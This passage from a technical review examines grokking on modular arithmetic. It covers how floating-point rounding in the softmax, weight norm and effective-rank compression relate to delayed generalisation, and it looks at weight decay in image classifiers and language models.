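As the right answer's score rises above the others, s approaches zero. 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits, so adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. s falls below that threshold once the right answer's score exceeds the wrong answers' combined level, log Σe^{z_c}, by about 16.6. The probability then rounds to 1, and the loss and the gradient that would raise the right answer's score both become zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

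The gradients that lower the wrong answers' scores remain, but they are not enough to keep the network improving. When Prieto and colleagues removed the gradient for the right answers from step 6,000 onwards, a network that would otherwise have generalised stopped improving.

Networks reach this limit because, once they have fitted the training pairs, they can lower the loss by scaling up their scores. In a ReLU network with three layers and no constant terms, increasing every weight by 18.5% multiplies every score by about 1.66. If the right answer leads a single rival by 10, this raises the lead to the rounding limit without changing any answer. In trained networks, the updates soon pointed largely along the existing weights, and in the output layers the cosine between the two reached 0.9.

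To test the explanation, Prieto and colleagues trained perceptrons with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped rising when the collapse began. Accuracy rose further when they calculated the softmax with 64-bit numbers, which moves the limit to about 36.7. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before test accuracy improved, even with 64-bit numbers. This may explain why weight decay seems most necessary when the training set is small.

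They then tried two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. With 40% of the pairs, the perceptrons then generalised without weight decay, while their norm rose substantially. The other remedy leaves the loss alone and removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

$$\nabla_\perp L=\nabla L-\frac{\theta\cdot\nabla L}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta .$$

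The remaining part can change the weights' direction but, for very small steps, not their norm. With this change to plain gradient descent, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first memorising the training pairs.

On this account, weight decay helps because it opposes the loss's outward push on the weights. Generalisation comes late because the network first scales up its weights until the two forces balance.

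The account may also explain why some shallow networks trained on squared error generalise without weight decay. Squared error penalises scores that overshoot their targets, so scaling up the scores does not keep lowering the loss. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise in the same settings, and rounding in the softmax cannot explain that failure.

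### Correcting the arithmetic alone

StableMax changes the loss as well as the arithmetic, so its success doesn't show that rounding error alone was the problem. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) keeps the usual loss and changes only how the computer calculates it. Standard code calculates the gradient for the right answer as 1/(1+s) − 1, which rounds to zero when s is tiny. The corrected code uses the equivalent −s/(1+s), which stays accurate.

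When perceptrons were trained without weight decay to calculate a² + b² modulo 97, test accuracy rose to 61% by about step 1,250 with both the standard and the corrected code. At that point the scores reached the 32-bit limit. Accuracy then fell to 23% with the standard code but rose to 85% with the corrected code. The drop happens because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, and that estimate shrinks while the gradients are rounded to zero. When the scores for a few examples fall back below the limit, their gradients return and Adam divides them by a very small number, which produces a huge step.

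This comparison is the best evidence that rounding can stop generalisation, because the loss and the optimiser were the same in both versions. But 85% is not complete generalisation, and the corrected code reached 100% on the same task with a weight decay of 0.2. The runs also used different values of a small constant in Adam, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference.

Weight decay still has an effect in accurate arithmetic, because it stops the scores from growing. Adam adds the small constant ε to the number by which it divides each gradient g, so the size of its step is roughly

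$$\frac{|g|}{|g|+\varepsilon}.$$

The step stays close to its full size as the gradient shrinks, as long as |g| is much larger than ε. The gradient shrinks as $e^{-m}$, where m is the right answer's margin over the wrong answers combined. Once |g| falls below ε, the step shrinks too, and weight decay can balance it. Barron and colleagues predict that the margin settles near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the default ε of 10⁻⁸. They measured 17.9 for addition modulo 31. Without weight decay, the margin kept rising.

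With the default settings, the margin therefore settles just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6, so rounding can cause problems even with weight decay. For addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, average test accuracy was 94.3% with the standard code and 100% with the corrected code.

Nanda and colleagues took the bends in the norm's curve at each phase as a sign that weight decay "drives progress towards the generalizing solution", but these results suggest that their runs without it may have failed because of rounding. Barron and colleagues note, however, that Nanda and colleagues used 64-bit numbers to reduce such errors, so their networks would have reached the limit later than in 32-bit arithmetic. Barron and colleagues also ran their accuracy comparison without decay on perceptrons and other operations, so it does not settle what happened in that transformer. Nanda and colleagues'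 runs show only that weight decay was necessary for their combination of training set, precision and training time.

### The norm as a control on speed

The clamp and the altered gradient of Prieto and colleagues both let training change the direction of the weights while preventing it from scaling them up. The clamp took effect only after memorisation, when the norm had already grown, whereas Prieto and colleagues altered the gradient from the start. This may be why their networks generalised without a delay.

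Networks without either restraint can still come to use the general rule. Prieto and colleagues cite proofs that, in networks such as ReLU perceptrons without bias terms, gradient descent keeps increasing the margin relative to the weight norm after the network has fitted the data. A rule that produces larger scores for the same norm can therefore gain on a memorised table while both grow. This extends the circuit efficiency argument to networks whose norm rises. Rounding errors can stop the process before the network comes to use the rule.

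The norm does not by itself determine how quickly a network generalises. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, an extra loss term that gave networks information about the task's structure raised their norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Some of these networks generalised early, in one case 2.75 times faster than the same network without the extra term, though others stalled. In the unsuccessful runs that copied these norms without the extra term, the scores grew to around 10,000, whereas the extra term had kept the probabilities moderate, at about 0.6 to 0.7. Better features and moderate scores can therefore offset the delay expected from a large norm.

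The norm can still be a useful indicator of grokking. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) compared 22 transformer runs. Ranking them by total norm correctly ordered about 98% of the pairs in which one run grokked and the other did not. But the runs used several strengths of weight decay, which affect both the norm and whether a run groks. Within runs at one strength, periods with a high norm were less sensitive to random changes in the weights than those with a low norm, so a high norm did not mark the most fragile part of training.

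The evidence therefore indicates that networks can generalise without their weight norm falling. In networks without layer normalisation that learn modular addition, however, a persistently higher norm slows generalisation, at least between about 0.85 and 1.3 times the usual value.

Compression could still be necessary, because a network can use fewer directions without its weights shrinking. The perceptrons in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* did this at a fixed norm. Networks with nearly equal norms can also differ in how many neurons they spread the calculation across. When Sager and colleagues equalised the size of the gradients that reached each neuron, the network used nearly all its neurons, as it did when they rescaled the decay, while the norm stayed within a few percent.

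## Whether dimensions fall before or after generalisation

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether a network has to compress before it generalises. They checked whether the number of directions falls before test accuracy rises, and whether lowering that number artificially makes the network generalise sooner. They concluded that compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause.

### When the effective rank falls

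The transformers suit the first test because the 29 that generalised all memorised within 250 steps but began to generalise between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Compression should come at about the same step in every run if it follows memorisation, but later in runs that generalised later if it is tied to generalisation.

Mehendale and Chopra mainly tracked the neuron input matrix, which carries the transformer's internal vector to the 512 neurons of its middle layer. Its effective rank fell twice. The first fall occurred because the random starting weights use all directions about equally, and weight decay had almost erased them by step 4,000, leaving mostly what training had added. This reduced the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value whether or not the network later generalised, so they measured the second fall from step 4,000 onwards.

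The second fall was steepest an average of 905 steps after the onset, and this point came after the onset in 27 of the 29 networks. The gap between this point and the onset had a standard deviation of 506 steps, compared with 4,234 for the gap between this point and memorisation. Mehendale and Chopra trained 15 of the networks after settling on this measure, and the average lag in those was 850 steps. The link between compression and the onset is therefore well established.

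However, the second fall began before its steepest point, on average 1,888 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 34%. By the onset, 37% of the fall was complete. In 28 of the 29 networks, test accuracy had passed 10% when the fall began. This counts against the idea that a network must compress before its accuracy can start to rise, though compression may still help raise accuracy from about a third to 100%.

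Comparing networks at the same training step gives a similar result. The table shows how many directions of the neuron input matrix account for 99% of the sum of its squared singular values, with the number of networks in brackets.

| Step | Before their onset | After their onset | Never generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 (17) | 43 (12) | 84 (1) |
| 12,500 | 72 (9) | 32 (20) | 86 (1) |
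| 15,000 | 67 (8) | 22 (21) | 81 (1) |

At step 5,000, before any network had generalised, the average was about 74, so networks that had not yet begun to generalise had barely compressed since then. The embedding matrix changed less. At step 15,000, it had about 44 such directions in networks that had not begun to generalise and 32 in those that had.

Mehendale and Chopra also compared these networks with seven transformers that memorised but had not generalised by the end of training. From step 4,000 onwards, the effective rank of the neuron input matrix fell by about 60% in the networks that generalised and by 15–23% in the other seven. The comparison is limited because six of the seven had a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 1. At a decay of 0.1, the unit of time 1/λ is 10,000 steps. The main networks took at least 6.5 units to generalise, which would be at least 65,000 steps at this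 decay, but training stopped at 25,000. The results show that a network compresses little before it generalises, but some of the seven might have generalised with longer training.

The order is clearer in perceptrons. Mehendale and Chopra trained 45 perceptrons with squared error on three tasks: addition modulo 97, addition modulo 113 and multiplication modulo 97. In every run, the effective rank of the first layer began to fall after the onset of generalisation. The average delay for addition modulo 97 was 6,367 steps.

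This late fall in the perceptrons comes from the growth of the strongest directions, which weight decay restrains. The effective rank fell by 14.9% after the onset without decay, but by 0.5% with a decay of 0.1. The onset hardly changed, coming at step 12,700 without decay and step 13,400 with it.

The size of the late fall depends on ε, the small constant that Adam adds when it rescales gradients. Late in training the gradients are far smaller than ε, so Adam in effect multiplies them by a fixed, very large learning rate. When Mehendale and Chopra raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ after the onset, the effective rank no longer fell, and test accuracy stayed at 100%.

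### Why reports of the timing disagree

Truong measured the embedding matrix and found that a plain transformer had completed 87% of its compression by the onset, which seems to contradict the 37% above. Much of the difference comes from the starting point. When Mehendale and Chopra included the early fall caused by the fading random weights, most of their transformers' compression also came before the onset:

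| Network and matrix | Fall counted | Share complete at the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Truong, plain transformer, embedding | All | 87% |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer, embedding | All | 78% |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer, neuron input | All | 68% |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer, neuron input | From step 4,000 | 37% |
| Truong, perceptron, embedding | All | 66% |
| Truong, transformer with layer normalisation, embedding | All | 25% |

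Weight decay therefore removes many directions before a network generalises. But the transformer that never generalised despite a weight decay of 1 had lost about as many directions by step 5,000 as the transformers that did, so this early compression is not enough to make a network generalise.

For the last row, Truong added layer normalisation to the plain transformer and changed nothing else, so the two models can be compared directly. With layer normalisation, three quarters of the compression came after the network had generalised, too late to have caused the generalisation. Even in the plain transformer, the effective rank settled after a lag of up to 0.63 times the training time needed to reach the onset of generalisation. Truong uses these lags to dispute an earlier report that low-rank solutions appear just as the test loss drops.

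In a rival report, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a transformer's final internal vectors spread over the 128 available dimensions. They used an entropy that runs from 0 for a single direction to 1 for a perfectly even spread. In ten transformers trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, the average entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time test accuracy reached 99%, equivalent to going from 44 equally used directions to 19. A rapid drop in entropy preceded 99% accuracy in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps.

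The drop in dimension begins 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy, but accuracy may well have been rising already, so this lead does not show that compression came before the rise. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, accuracy was already about 60% roughly 1,000 steps before it reached 95%. If the drop did begin during a similar rise, the two reports agree.

Truong and colleagues also state that the entropy falls below a critical value of 0.609 before generalisation in every run. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the onset of generalisation, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some runs reached 99% accuracy while still above it.

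In a perceptron trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The perceptron's internal vectors showed almost no Fourier pattern. A network can therefore compress strongly into directions that are useless for the general rule.

Regular patterns may appear before dimensions fall. Truong cites a finding that a measure of agreement between Fourier components reached its final level about 1,700 steps before the onset. But *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), the revised version of the cited work, withdraws the claim that this agreement causes grokking. It also reports that the measure is a poor predictor of when grokking occurs, and that the original significance test was faulty because shuffling the labels produced essentially no variation.

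Mehendale and Chopra found a similar problem with a measure of how closely each embedding dimension resembles a single wave. It rose in nearly every transformer that later generalised, but also in all seven that did not. A more regular layout is therefore not a reliable sign that a network is about to generalise.

### Counting the directions a network needs

Effective rank describes a matrix, but a network may not depend on every direction in it. A common test deletes the weakest directions one by one until accuracy drops. Mehendale and Chopra show that this test can make a network look compressed when it is not, because accuracy depends only on which score is highest.

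Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the number of first-layer directions that Mehendale and Chopra's perceptrons needed to keep 99% of their test accuracy fell from 110 to 65, out of 128. Over the same period, the median margin by which the right answer led rose from 0.105 to 0.470. If deleting some directions lowers the right answer's score by 0.1 and raises a rival's by 0.1, the network gets the answer wrong at the earlier margin but still gets it right at the later one.

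They therefore counted the directions needed to keep the scores themselves almost unchanged, so that the total difference was at most 10% of the scores' norm. For cross-entropy networks, they first subtracted the average score for each pair, which has no effect on the probabilities. In the perceptrons trained with squared error, the new count did not fall:

| Perceptron, first layer | Directions to keep accuracy | Directions to keep scores |
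|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 116 |
| Step 11,000, before the onset | 119 | 122 |
| Step 20,000 | 65 | 122 |
| Step 100,000 | 89 | 127 |

These networks had generalised completely while still using nearly all their directions, so generalisation does not require few dimensions. The kernel machines of Mallinar and colleagues also generalised with features that were not low-rank, although some low-rank models generalise too.

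However, this count has its own bias towards high values. With squared error, the target score is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, and this target contains all the frequencies equally. Leaving out one frequency changes the target by √(2/97), or 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit, so a perceptron that fits these targets must keep nearly every direction to pass the test. When only the margins had to stay within 10%, the count did fall, from 124 directions to 113, before rising to 121.

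Cross-entropy does not require every frequency, so perceptrons trained with it provide a fairer test. They needed about 120 directions both just before and just after the onset of generalisation. The count fell only later, reaching 81 at one learning rate and 70 at another by the end of training.

In the transformers, the count fell while accuracy was rising. The table shows the average for the neuron input matrix of the 29 networks, lined up by their onsets:

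| Test accuracy | Directions needed to keep the scores |
|---|---|
| 16% | 28.0 |
| 26% | 25.7 |
| 58% | 21.0 |
| 82% | 18.3 |
| 97% | 15.9 |
| 99.9% | 13.9 |

At the end of training, the embedding, the unembedding and the neurons' input and output matrices each needed between 8 and 13 directions. The embedding needed about eight, as expected from its roughly four frequencies. In the transformers that had not generalised, the counts remained two to nine times as high.

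By this measure, more of the compression happens before the onset than effective rank suggests. For the unembedding and the two neuron matrices, the count had completed half of its fall by 740 to 960 steps before the onset. The excluded loss of Nanda and colleagues, which rises as a network stops relying on memorised answers, was halfway up at about the same time. The restricted loss, which shows when the Fourier circuit can work alone, had passed its halfway point about 1,000 steps earlier. The circuit therefore seems to form first, and the matrices then narrow at about the same time as the network loses the memorised answers.

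The embedding was halfway through its fall in dimensions around the onset of generalisation, later than the unembedding. This fits Tan and colleagues' proposal that the output weights organise first and the embeddings follow, although a count of directions does not show when either layer formed circles.

### Limiting the rank from the start

To test what happens when a network has fewer directions to begin with, which timing cannot show, Mehendale and Chopra replaced one weight matrix W with a product AB of inner dimension r, so that its rank could not exceed r. They trained five transformers at each limit. The controls used the same product with r = 128, which does not restrict the rank.

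| Matrix | Largest rank allowed | Networks that generalised | Average onset of those that did | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None factorised | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 | 100% |
| Neuron input | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 99.6% |
| Neuron input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 98.4% |
| Neuron input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 95.5% |
| Neuron input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 94.5% |
| Neuron input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 50.6% |
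| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 100% |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 31.8% |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 83.1% |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – | 11.9% |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – | 13.7% |

The controls are necessary because factorising a matrix changes training even without a rank limit. A gradient step on A and B changes their product differently from a step on W. Weight decay on the factors also penalises the nuclear norm of the product, an effect that is strong at the transformer's decay of 1 and negligible at the perceptron's 0.01.

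Factorising the perceptron's first layer without limiting its rank moved the onset of generalisation from step 12,483 to step 1,667. With rank limits of 64 and 32, the onset came at steps 2,450 and 4,133. Both limits therefore delayed generalisation relative to the factorised layer with no limit, but a comparison with only the ordinary perceptron would have suggested that they sped it up. In *Decomposed Learning*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also reduced or even removed the delay before generalisation on modular addition by writing weight matrices as the product of the three factors in a singular value decomposition, which does not in itself limit the rank.

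The transformer results give no evidence that limiting the rank helps. A trained network needs only about 13 directions of the neuron input matrix, so limits of 32, 24 and 16 leave room for the solution, but none of them made generalisation start earlier on average. In the factorised controls, the matrix ended with an effective rank between 8 and 12, so those networks could reach a compact solution without a limit.

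However, five runs per setting are too few to rule out a useful effect, because the onsets varied by several thousand steps within each setting. For the neuron input matrix, the difference between the control and a limit of 32 is 250 steps, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 7,000 steps. A limit of 32 could therefore halve the wait or lengthen it by half, and these runs would be too few to detect it.

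The embedding results are also erratic. A limit of 32 allows every solution that a limit of 24 allows, but only one network generalised at 32, compared with four at 24. If the true success rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The average generalisation times for the limited embeddings look slightly earlier than the control's, but they leave out the networks that failed. Some of those networks may have generalised with more training, since the controls took 18,050 steps on average and the main transformers trained for only 25,000.

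Mehendale and Chopra state that limiting the number of directions in the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising. Five of those runs had a limit of 8, which is about the number the finished embedding needs, so they had almost no spare directions. Without those five, 10 of 15 runs failed, which still suggests that spare directions help.

One possible reason is that a network needs more directions to find the rule than to apply it. Early in training, many frequencies are present at low strength and only a few survive, so a narrow embedding may offer fewer good candidates. This would explain why limiting the rank hurts in these experiments, but they applied the limits from the first step, so they do not show what happens if a network loses directions later. Removing directions during the plateau, after memorisation, and then continuing training would test this directly.

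The same reservation applies to their other intervention, a nuclear-norm penalty on the perceptron's first layer. At a strength of 10⁻⁷, the penalty lowered the effective rank at step 11,500 from 115.9 to 78.5 and delayed the onset from step 12,700 to 16,200. By the end of training, the effective rank had risen to 100.7, so the network had regained many of the lost directions. A penalty three times as strong prevented learning. The delay is good evidence that early compression does not help this perceptron, but it is weak evidence about transformers because the perceptron's usual solution needs nearly all its directions.

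### Trying to prevent compression

Truong and colleagues tried the opposite intervention. To keep the networks' final internal vectors spread out, they replaced each example's vector z at every training step with 0.9z + 0.1z′, where z′ belongs to another example in the same batch. The average onset of generalisation moved from step 14,360 to step 19,420. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of ordinary runs, 28 of 30 networks generalised, with an average onset at step 22,664.

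They interpret the second result as evidence that compression, not the weight norm, drives generalisation. But the mixing does not directly change how evenly the vectors spread over their directions. If z and z′ come from unrelated examples, the mixture's variance in every direction is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, times the original variance, so the entropy stays the same. The mixing does contaminate every vector with information about a different answer, which could slow learning by itself. The entropy would then fall later because generalisation came later.

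The control also lacks networks with rescaled weights but no mixing, so rescaling may account for part of the longer delay. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that altered gradients and changes in AdamW's running estimates could contribute to it. All ten networks with mixing alone still generalised.

### Penalties that speed up generalisation

In some experiments, pressure towards low rank makes networks generalise sooner, the opposite of Mehendale and Chopra's result. Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, begins with attention layers that normalise their queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much information passes between positions. Rescaling the matrices that produce these vectors therefore doesn't change the output. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the matrices by the same fraction in every direction, so it cannot simplify what they compute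 once the loss gradient has vanished.

Li's alternative subtracts the same amount from every singular value. Like a nuclear-norm penalty, it can remove a weak direction completely while hardly changing a strong one.

A two-layer transformer trained with this low-rank decay on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while accuracy with ordinary decay was still below 50%. The stable rank of the query and key matrices (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) fell first, from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps.

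Li scaled each low-rank step to the same length as an ordinary decay step at the same setting, so the comparison is partly matched. But low-rank decay skipped the embeddings and output weights, while ordinary decay acted on nearly all the weights, so the two differ in more than their effect on rank. Li also tested ordinary decay only up to 0.05, a twentieth of the value Mehendale and Chopra used. At the usual learning rate of 0.001, decay this weak has a timescale of 20,000 steps, and a network would probably not generalise within 3,000. Li adds that the result still needs repeating from several random starts and does not establish that rank collapse causes generalisation.

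Query and key matrices can also have low rank for reasons unrelated to the rule. In the one-layer transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, the query matrix had only four directions, one per attention head, both in the networks that generalised and in every network that did not. Only the equals sign's query affects the answer, so each head needs only one query vector. Li's two-layer network does not have quite this restriction, but the one-layer result shows why the rank of attention matrices is a poor stand-in for the rank of the embedding.

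The perceptrons in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, which have a separate embedding matrix, generalised sooner under a stronger nuclear-norm penalty. Stronger penalties on absolute values and on squared weights had the same effect, so the faster generalisation does not depend on penalising rank. Mehendale and Chopra's results with their penalty seem to conflict with this, but the difference may come from the networks used. Their perceptron generalises without any penalty, so it gains nothing from one that opposes its usual solution.

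Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani used a more specific penalty in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*. They converted the embedding and unembedding into strengths of different frequencies and penalised the sum of their absolute values. This favours a few clean frequencies and made training up to three times faster.

Such a penalty lowers the number of dimensions, but it also favours particular patterns. Applying the same penalty after a random rotation of the Fourier basis could separate the two effects, because it would still favour few components but no longer favour waves. If the rotated penalty gave no speed-up, the original benefit would come from the regular layout. By itself, the result supports the view that the right features matter at least as strongly as it supports the view that having few dimensions matters.

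### Compressing networks that have learned several tasks

Training one network on several operations tests whether a general solution must be compact. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained some two-layer transformers on both addition and multiplication modulo 97, and others on those two operations plus the sum of two squares. Every network trained with weight decay generalised, but none trained without it did so within the time allowed.

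Xu found that in the finished solutions, the change in the weights since the start of training lay in very few directions and yet was hard to compress. Xu recorded all the weights at up to 100 moments during training and found the main directions in which they had moved. About four to eight of these directions were enough to rebuild a network that solved every task. But each direction is a complete set of changes to some 300,000 weights, and a few such changes can add up to matrices of full rank, so the number of directions does not show how many dimensions the embeddings use.

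For the compression test, Xu took the difference between each final and initial weight matrix, kept its strongest directions and added the result back to the initial matrix. Accuracy was at chance with 64 of the 128 directions and above 99% with all 128.

This does not show that the final matrices need all their directions. At a weight decay of 1, the networks generalised after about 13,000 steps, and by then decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights to about two millionths of their size. The difference between the final and starting matrices is therefore mostly the learned weights minus the whole random starting matrix. Keeping only half the directions of that difference puts much of the random matrix back into the network, which could ruin its answers even if the learned weights were low-rank.

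A matched test would keep only some directions of the final matrices. Mehendale and Chopra did this for single-task transformers and kept 99.8% of the test accuracy with 13 directions of the neuron input matrix. Networks that learn several tasks may well need more directions. Dalal and colleagues found that addition and subtraction share frequencies, while addition and multiplication use different Fourier patterns that overlap in the same embedding dimensions.

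During training, Xu also removed some of the component of each gradient that lay outside the main directions of movement. In one two-task network, removing 1% of this component delayed generalisation by 29%, removing 7% tripled the time to generalisation, and removing between 10% and 25% prevented generalisation within 50,000 steps. Removing half, however, delayed it by only 163%. These results come from a single random start, so the exact percentages mean little. The smaller removals still agree with the rank limits in that keeping training closer to a few directions slowed generalisation.

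## Whether the same happens outside modular arithmetic

Modular addition is an unusual task. Its symbols have an exact cyclic order, a small network can memorise the training set, and experimenters usually train for many times longer than weight decay needs to take effect. Image classifiers and language models meet few of these conditions, so in those models smaller weights, fewer embedding dimensions and a regular layout may appear separately, or for reasons other than weight decay.

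### Composing permutations

The tasks most similar to modular addition are the tables of other groups. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into a third and each can be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form the group S₅. Power and colleagues found that weight decay helped networks learn its table, but they measured only accuracy, not the dimension of the embeddings.

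A representation of a group assigns each element a matrix ρ(a) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The rotations of a circle are a representation of addition modulo p. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks multiply such matrices and score each answer c by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

$$z_c=\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big).$$

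For rotations this equals 2cos ω(a+b−c), twice the score in the Fourier circuit. They found this algorithm in networks trained on several groups. The representations a network used varied from run to run, much as frequencies do in modular addition.

S₅ has a representation by 4 × 4 matrices in which the trace is the number of objects left in place, minus one. The right answer scores 4. The closest wrong answers differ from it by swapping two objects, which leaves three in place, so they score 2. One representation therefore gives a wide margin, whereas a single circle at p = 97 gives a margin of about 0.002. Each matrix has 16 entries, so the layout takes 16 dimensions out of a possible 120.

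Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, disputed the algorithm. They argued that their networks for S₅ and S₆ rely on cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. In S₅, for example, the 24 permutations that send the first object to the third place form a coset. Several cosets that contain the answer are together enough to identify it. McCracken and colleagues describe modular addition in a similar way. On both accounts the layout follows the structure of the group, so regular layouts are not limited to circles. The dispute has no direct bearing on whether weight decay produces these layouts.

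### Rank in image classifiers

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, give a reason for low rank that needs no product of decayed matrices. It concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. For an ordinary layer, the gradient from one example is a column times a row, a matrix of rank 1. A step on B examples therefore adds a matrix of rank at most B. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks everything the layer learned earlier by a fraction λ. After n steps,

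$$W=(1-\lambda)^n\,W_{\text{old}}+(\text{a matrix of rank at most } nB).$$

The first term fades, so recent updates make up nearly all of W. If the norm of W settles down, W eventually lies within a relative distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

$$\frac{B\,\ln(2/\epsilon)}{\lambda}.$$

The bound does not depend on the data or the layer's width, but it is loose. One example, chosen to show that the bound can be informative, used a batch size of 6, λ = 0.0016 and a network 10,000 units wide. With ε = 0.3, the bound is about 7,100. For Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, with 2,822 pairs per step and λ = 0.001, it would exceed five million even if the theorem covered AdamW. Their matrices have at most 128 directions, so this mechanism cannot explain their compression.

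The bound suggests that stronger decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches should all lower the rank. Galanti and colleagues tested each change by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the rank fell as expected. Without weight decay, batch size had almost no effect on the rank. They found similar results with perceptrons and a small vision transformer.

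Lower rank brought little improvement in accuracy. When Galanti and colleagues compared networks that fitted the training images perfectly, smaller batches gave both lower rank and slightly better test accuracy. Smaller batches also make the gradients noisier, which could improve accuracy by itself. They conclude that low rank is probably not necessary for generalisation.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* extends the comparison to an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a small language model, each trained at four strengths of weight decay, from zero to very high. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank in all four networks. Moderate decay could also improve performance on unseen data, but at the highest strengths the weights collapsed towards zero and performance fell sharply. The strength at which this happened depended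 on the task and the architecture.

Rank also fell during training at ordinary settings, because the largest singular values grew faster than the others, as they did in Mehendale and Chopra's perceptrons. Deleting the smaller half of the singular values in nearly every matrix hardly changed the loss, but deleting the larger half made it much worse.

The data also affect rank. In the same work, perceptrons fitted images with either true or random labels. The middle layers had much lower rank with true labels, even without weight decay. Categories with common visual features can share directions, but randomly labelled categories have few features in common. Low rank in a classifier is therefore not always a sign of weight decay. It also doesn't come with circles, since the usual regular layout in classifiers is the simplex of neural collapse.

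### Weights and attention in language models

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so there is no long period after memorisation in which weight decay could act alone. Their weights also tend to grow during training. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared models with about one billion weights, trained with and without weight decay. The spread of the weights grew in both cases, but it grew less with decay, and the model trained with decay did better on later tests. Weight decay here limits growth rather than shrinking a network that has already fitted its data.

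Attention layers are the natural place to look for fewer dimensions because they multiply weight matrices directly. The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, and the value matrix and output projection form another such product. By the nuclear-norm identity, weight decay on the individual matrices should remove weak directions from both products.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested this in language models with 125 million weights, trained on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They varied the decay in the attention layers and in the multilayer perceptrons separately. Stronger attention decay clearly lowered the rank of both products. They found the same in a vision transformer trained on photographs. The table gives the language models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on unseen text.

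| Perceptron decay | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Kobayashi and colleagues warn that forcing attention into fewer directions can damage a language model. The damage here is small, since an attention decay of 0.25 was worse than 0.1 in every row but about as good as no attention decay. Decay in the perceptrons, which the theory of products does not cover directly, improved perplexity more than decay in attention did, so a benefit from weight decay is not by itself evidence of a benefit from low rank.

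In Llama 2, a published language model with seven billion weights, the query and key matrices were nearly balanced, as were the value and output matrices. Weight decay was therefore in effect penalising the nuclear norm of each pair's product, but this doesn't show that the penalty was strong enough to remove many directions.

### Stronger decay in larger models

Experiments on larger models suggest that the usual penalty is indeed too weak. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied the decay in two families of language models, OLMo-2 and Llama-2, with up to four billion weights. In OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion weights, the common setting of 0.1 left both attention products, query-key and value, close to full rank. A setting of 1 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value product at nearly full rank. In the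 Llama-2 models, the rank of the value product was stable up to a setting of 1, but at higher settings both the rank and the models' performance collapsed.

(Full rank has a restricted meaning here. Each attention head works with far fewer dimensions than the model's internal vectors have, which limits the rank of its products whatever the decay.)

A given weight decay setting shrinks the weights more slowly in the OLMo-2 models than in the grokking experiments, because the learning rate is lower. At the models' highest learning rate, 0.0004, a setting of 0.1 shrinks the weights by a fraction of 0.00004 per step, so one unit of time is 25,000 steps. The shorter OLMo-2 runs lasted about 14,000 steps, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformer trained for about ten units before it generalised. With a setting of 1, the shorter OLMo-2 runs last nearly six units at most, so decay has more time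 to act.

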